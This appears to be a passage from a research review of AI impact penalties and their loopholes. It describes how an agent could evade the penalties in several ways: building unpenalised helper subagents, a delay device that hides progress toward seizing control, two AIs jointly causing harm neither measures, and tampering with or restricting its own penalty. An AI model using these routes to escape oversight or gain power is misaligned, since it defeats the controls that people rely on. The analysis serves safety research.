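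The blog post *Appendix* describes a simple case. A robot lives in a long corridor and earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. Gaining this ability represents becoming very powerful. The designer wants to prevent that, so the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

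At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three turns. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable value is 0.9³, or 0.73. One step toward the teleporter would raise this to 0.81, and one step away would lower it to 0.66. At this stage, a heavy enough penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter all the way.

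Now suppose there are parts lying nearby from which the robot can build a helper, which Armstrong calls a subagent.

| Stage | Robot's turns to the red button | Helper's turns to the red button | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot builds the helper | 3 | Not yet active | 0 |
| The robot stops, and the helper sets off | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The helper reaches a teleporter | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The helper teleports to the blue button | 3 | 1 | 0 |

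The penalty depends only on the robot's own column, which never changes. Once the helper is active, the robot does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under a stepwise baseline. The helper needs three turns to finish the job, so this plan is faster whenever walking to the blue button would take over three turns longer than building the helper.

The robot avoids the penalty only if the helper does not simply obey it. If the helper would carry the robot to the red button on request, the robot's attainable value would rise and the penalty would apply. The robot therefore avoids the penalty by giving up control of something powerful, which is close to the opposite of what a designer would want.

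Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), examines other baselines. In one world, the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The robot starts eight turns from a red button, and the penalty applies if it comes any closer. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot must take a 28-turn detour. A helper can take the short route and arrive in 9 turns, because its position doesn't affect how far the robot is from the red button. Building the helper saves time if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

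This baseline still restrains the helper somewhat. If the helper were about to press the red button, the robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the penalty would apply. The penalty was meant to keep the agent from gaining an ability, but now it only discourages using that ability. Armstrong concludes that, with this baseline, helpers let an agent gain more power than the penalty should allow, but not lose more. Relative reachability, which penalises lost options, therefore still mostly works, while attainable utility preservation mostly fails to limit the agent's power. With a stepwise baseline, helpers can defeat both penalties.

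Armstrong designed the helpers' programs himself, so his results prove that the formulas have these loopholes, but not that a trained agent would find them. He argues that the result is general, though an agent with many auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many more conditions at once.

### Attempts to count the helper

The obvious fix is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but then the designer has to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong asks what would happen if the robot rolled a boulder down the corridor instead. The boulder's momentum prevents it from turning toward the red button, just as a fixed program prevents a helper from turning. It's hard to say why the measure should consider what the helper could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

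A designer could avoid the definition by penalising any increase in anyone's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. This penalty would cover helpers and boulders, but also people, so the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies less on the impact penalty. It gives a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, five separate objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and completing a task with a bounded reward. The weights are so far apart that the agent never trades a higher objective for a lower one. For example, if the smallest difference that matters on a higher objective is 0.01 and all the lower ones together can vary by 10 points, a weight above 1,000 on the higher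 objective is enough. Nayebi states a theorem that extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, even if the agent has learned each objective with some error. However, the guarantee covers accepting correction, and low impact ranks only fourth.

Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. An agent usually gathers power to serve its own goal, so penalizing it for becoming better able to achieve that goal should remove the reason to build a powerful helper. If the agent had the helper keep this ability from growing, it would also lose the benefit of having the helper. However, breaking a vase doesn't make the agent better able to achieve its own goal, so this version no longer penalizes breaking it. Armstrong also found a way around this version that depends on timing.

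### A device that makes each step look free

A penalty can add up wrongly over time without any trickery. For example, an agent can avoid most of a quadratic penalty by splitting one push into many. With a stepwise baseline, a clever agent might avoid the penalty altogether. Progress counts as impact under that baseline only because pausing for a step would put the agent behind. In an online discussion of an early version of Turner's measure, a commenter described a device that would keep a pause from putting the agent behind.

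Suppose the agent can seize control of its world in 100 steps, and control would help it with every auxiliary goal. It first builds a device that watches it for the next 100 steps. If the agent pauses at any point, the device does nothing. If the agent works without a break, the device delays it by one step at the end.

| | Steps to control if the agent keeps working | Steps to control if it pauses once |
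|---|---|---|
| Without the device | 100 | 101 |
| With the device | 101 | 101 |

With the device, working and pausing lead to control at the same time, so the penalty for working is zero at every step. Without it, the hundred small penalties would add up to about 0.63 before weighting, if control is worth 1 point under an auxiliary goal and the discount factor is 0.99. Building the device delays the takeover by only one step. It does incur a small penalty, because it delays every goal by one step.

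Turner agreed that the device would defeat the immediate comparison. But his measure also had a long-term comparison, in which the agent stops partway through its plan and stays idle for a long time. Like the inaction rollouts described earlier, this would reveal the progress the agent had already made. The commenter suggested adding a machine that undoes all the agent's work if the agent goes idle for good. Because the agent would never go idle for good before it had control, the machine would only have to work in the imagined futures used for the comparison. Turner objected that undoing the work would use up resources and have an impact of its own, and that the machine would be hard to build without first gaining power.

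Turner also had a filter that allowed an action only if it helped the agent's own goal more than doing nothing would. Building a device that delays the agent fails this test. The commenter replied that most useful work might fail it too. Suppose making a paperclip takes five steps, and the agent's best long-term plan is to seize control as soon as possible. After the first step, an agent free to pursue its goal would abandon the paperclip and seize control, so by this test the first step achieved nothing. Turner accepted that the filter would block some good actions but thought he could adjust it. The commenter doubted that any setting would allow useful actions and still block the tricks. They didn't settle the question.

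Armstrong used the same kind of delay against Turner's later proposal. Suppose the agent is building a helper that will pursue the agent's goal. It programs the helper to waste one turn if the agent finishes on time, and to start immediately if the agent finishes a turn late. Pausing for a turn during construction then doesn't change when the helper starts work. The agent's expected success at its own goal is the same whether it builds or pauses, so the penalty is zero even though the agent is building a very powerful helper.

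These exchanges are about hypothetical machines. The closest experimental evidence comes from the off-switch gridworld, where the agents without rollouts didn't have to build anything because the loophole was already in the environment's rules.

### Several agents at once

In Armstrong and Levinstein's laser example, two AIs together deflect an asteroid, but each measures its impact as if the other were off, so neither counts the deflection. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this scheme still rules out other dangerous actions, such as escaping or hiding something harmful in the coordinates, because those would count as impact even with the other AI off.

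But the scheme doesn't rule out a harm that requires both AIs. If each releases a chemical that is harmless alone and the two chemicals combine into a poison, each AI's measured impact is zero for the same reason as with the laser.

Having each AI take the other's behaviour as given doesn't help. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each would do all the work if the other did nothing. Each can then reason that the world would look the same if it did nothing.

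| | Measured impact if the other AI is assumed off | Measured impact if the other AI is taken as given | Actual joint impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laser, which needs both AIs | None | Large | Large |
| The shared task, which needs only one | Large | None | Large |

Each way of measuring misses one of these cases. An agent could also create the second case on purpose by building a backup of itself, so that its own actions would appear to make no difference.

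Comparing the actual world with one in which no AI is running would catch both cases. The designer would then have to decide which systems count, as with the helper and the boulder. Each AI would also be penalised for changes the others made, giving it a reason to interfere with them.

Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, even if none does alone. In the simplest case, their impacts add up. With a weight of 100 and a goal worth at most 1 point, each agent's measured impact can be at most 0.01. Together, 10,000 such agents could reach a total of 100, which is the limit for a single agent with a weight of 0.01. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs. This could stop an AI from deliberately relying on the others, but it is hard to see how it would stop their separate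 effects from accumulating. They call it a patch for one problem and say that a proof that no further problems exist would be much more useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered a way to extend the laser scheme to AIs that can see each other running. Each AI would assume the other is off and work out general rules, such as "don't take over the world". It would then build a subagent that follows these rules whether or not the other AI is on. But the rule "if the other AI is off, do nothing, and if it is on, start a nuclear war" also fits the assumption. People can see that this isn't what the designer meant by low impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such rules formally.

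### Whether the agent keeps the penalty

Even a perfect penalty restrains the agent only as long as the agent keeps it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI computes the penalty, R, using its own probability estimates, so an AI that changes how it makes those estimates may also change its penalty. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment because it would foresee the harm a less careful version of itself could do. They don't find this fully reassuring, because it depends on how the designer defined the penalty. If R is "the output of that box over there", the AI can lower R by tampering with the box. Even if the formula is safe, it may depend on an earlier stage of processing that the AI can change.

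The standard remedy for tampering is to have the agent judge every future by its present standards. Such an agent sees that tampering with the box would change the reading but not the impact. This doesn't help if the change also lowers the penalty under the present formula. In the world with the 28-turn detour, the robot could, without a helper, disable its own steering so that it can only walk straight ahead. It could then take the short route past the red button without a penalty, because it could never turn toward the button. Armstrong's general point is that if a penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions.

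Armstrong and Levinstein also cite an argument that an agent will try to change any goal that isn't a utility function, meaning a fixed way of scoring outcomes, but they left the analysis for later work. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) addresses a related problem. An objective is time-inconsistent if the plan that looks best now is not the one the agent will prefer later, which gives the agent a reason to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong concluded that this happens because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do under its possible policies, not because the stepwise baseline resets at every turn, so a different baseline wouldn't fix it.

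A penalty on actual outcomes, such as a deduction for each broken vase, doesn't depend on possible policies and so avoids this source of inconsistency. But it lacks the early penalty on gaining power, which was the main attraction of attainable utility preservation.
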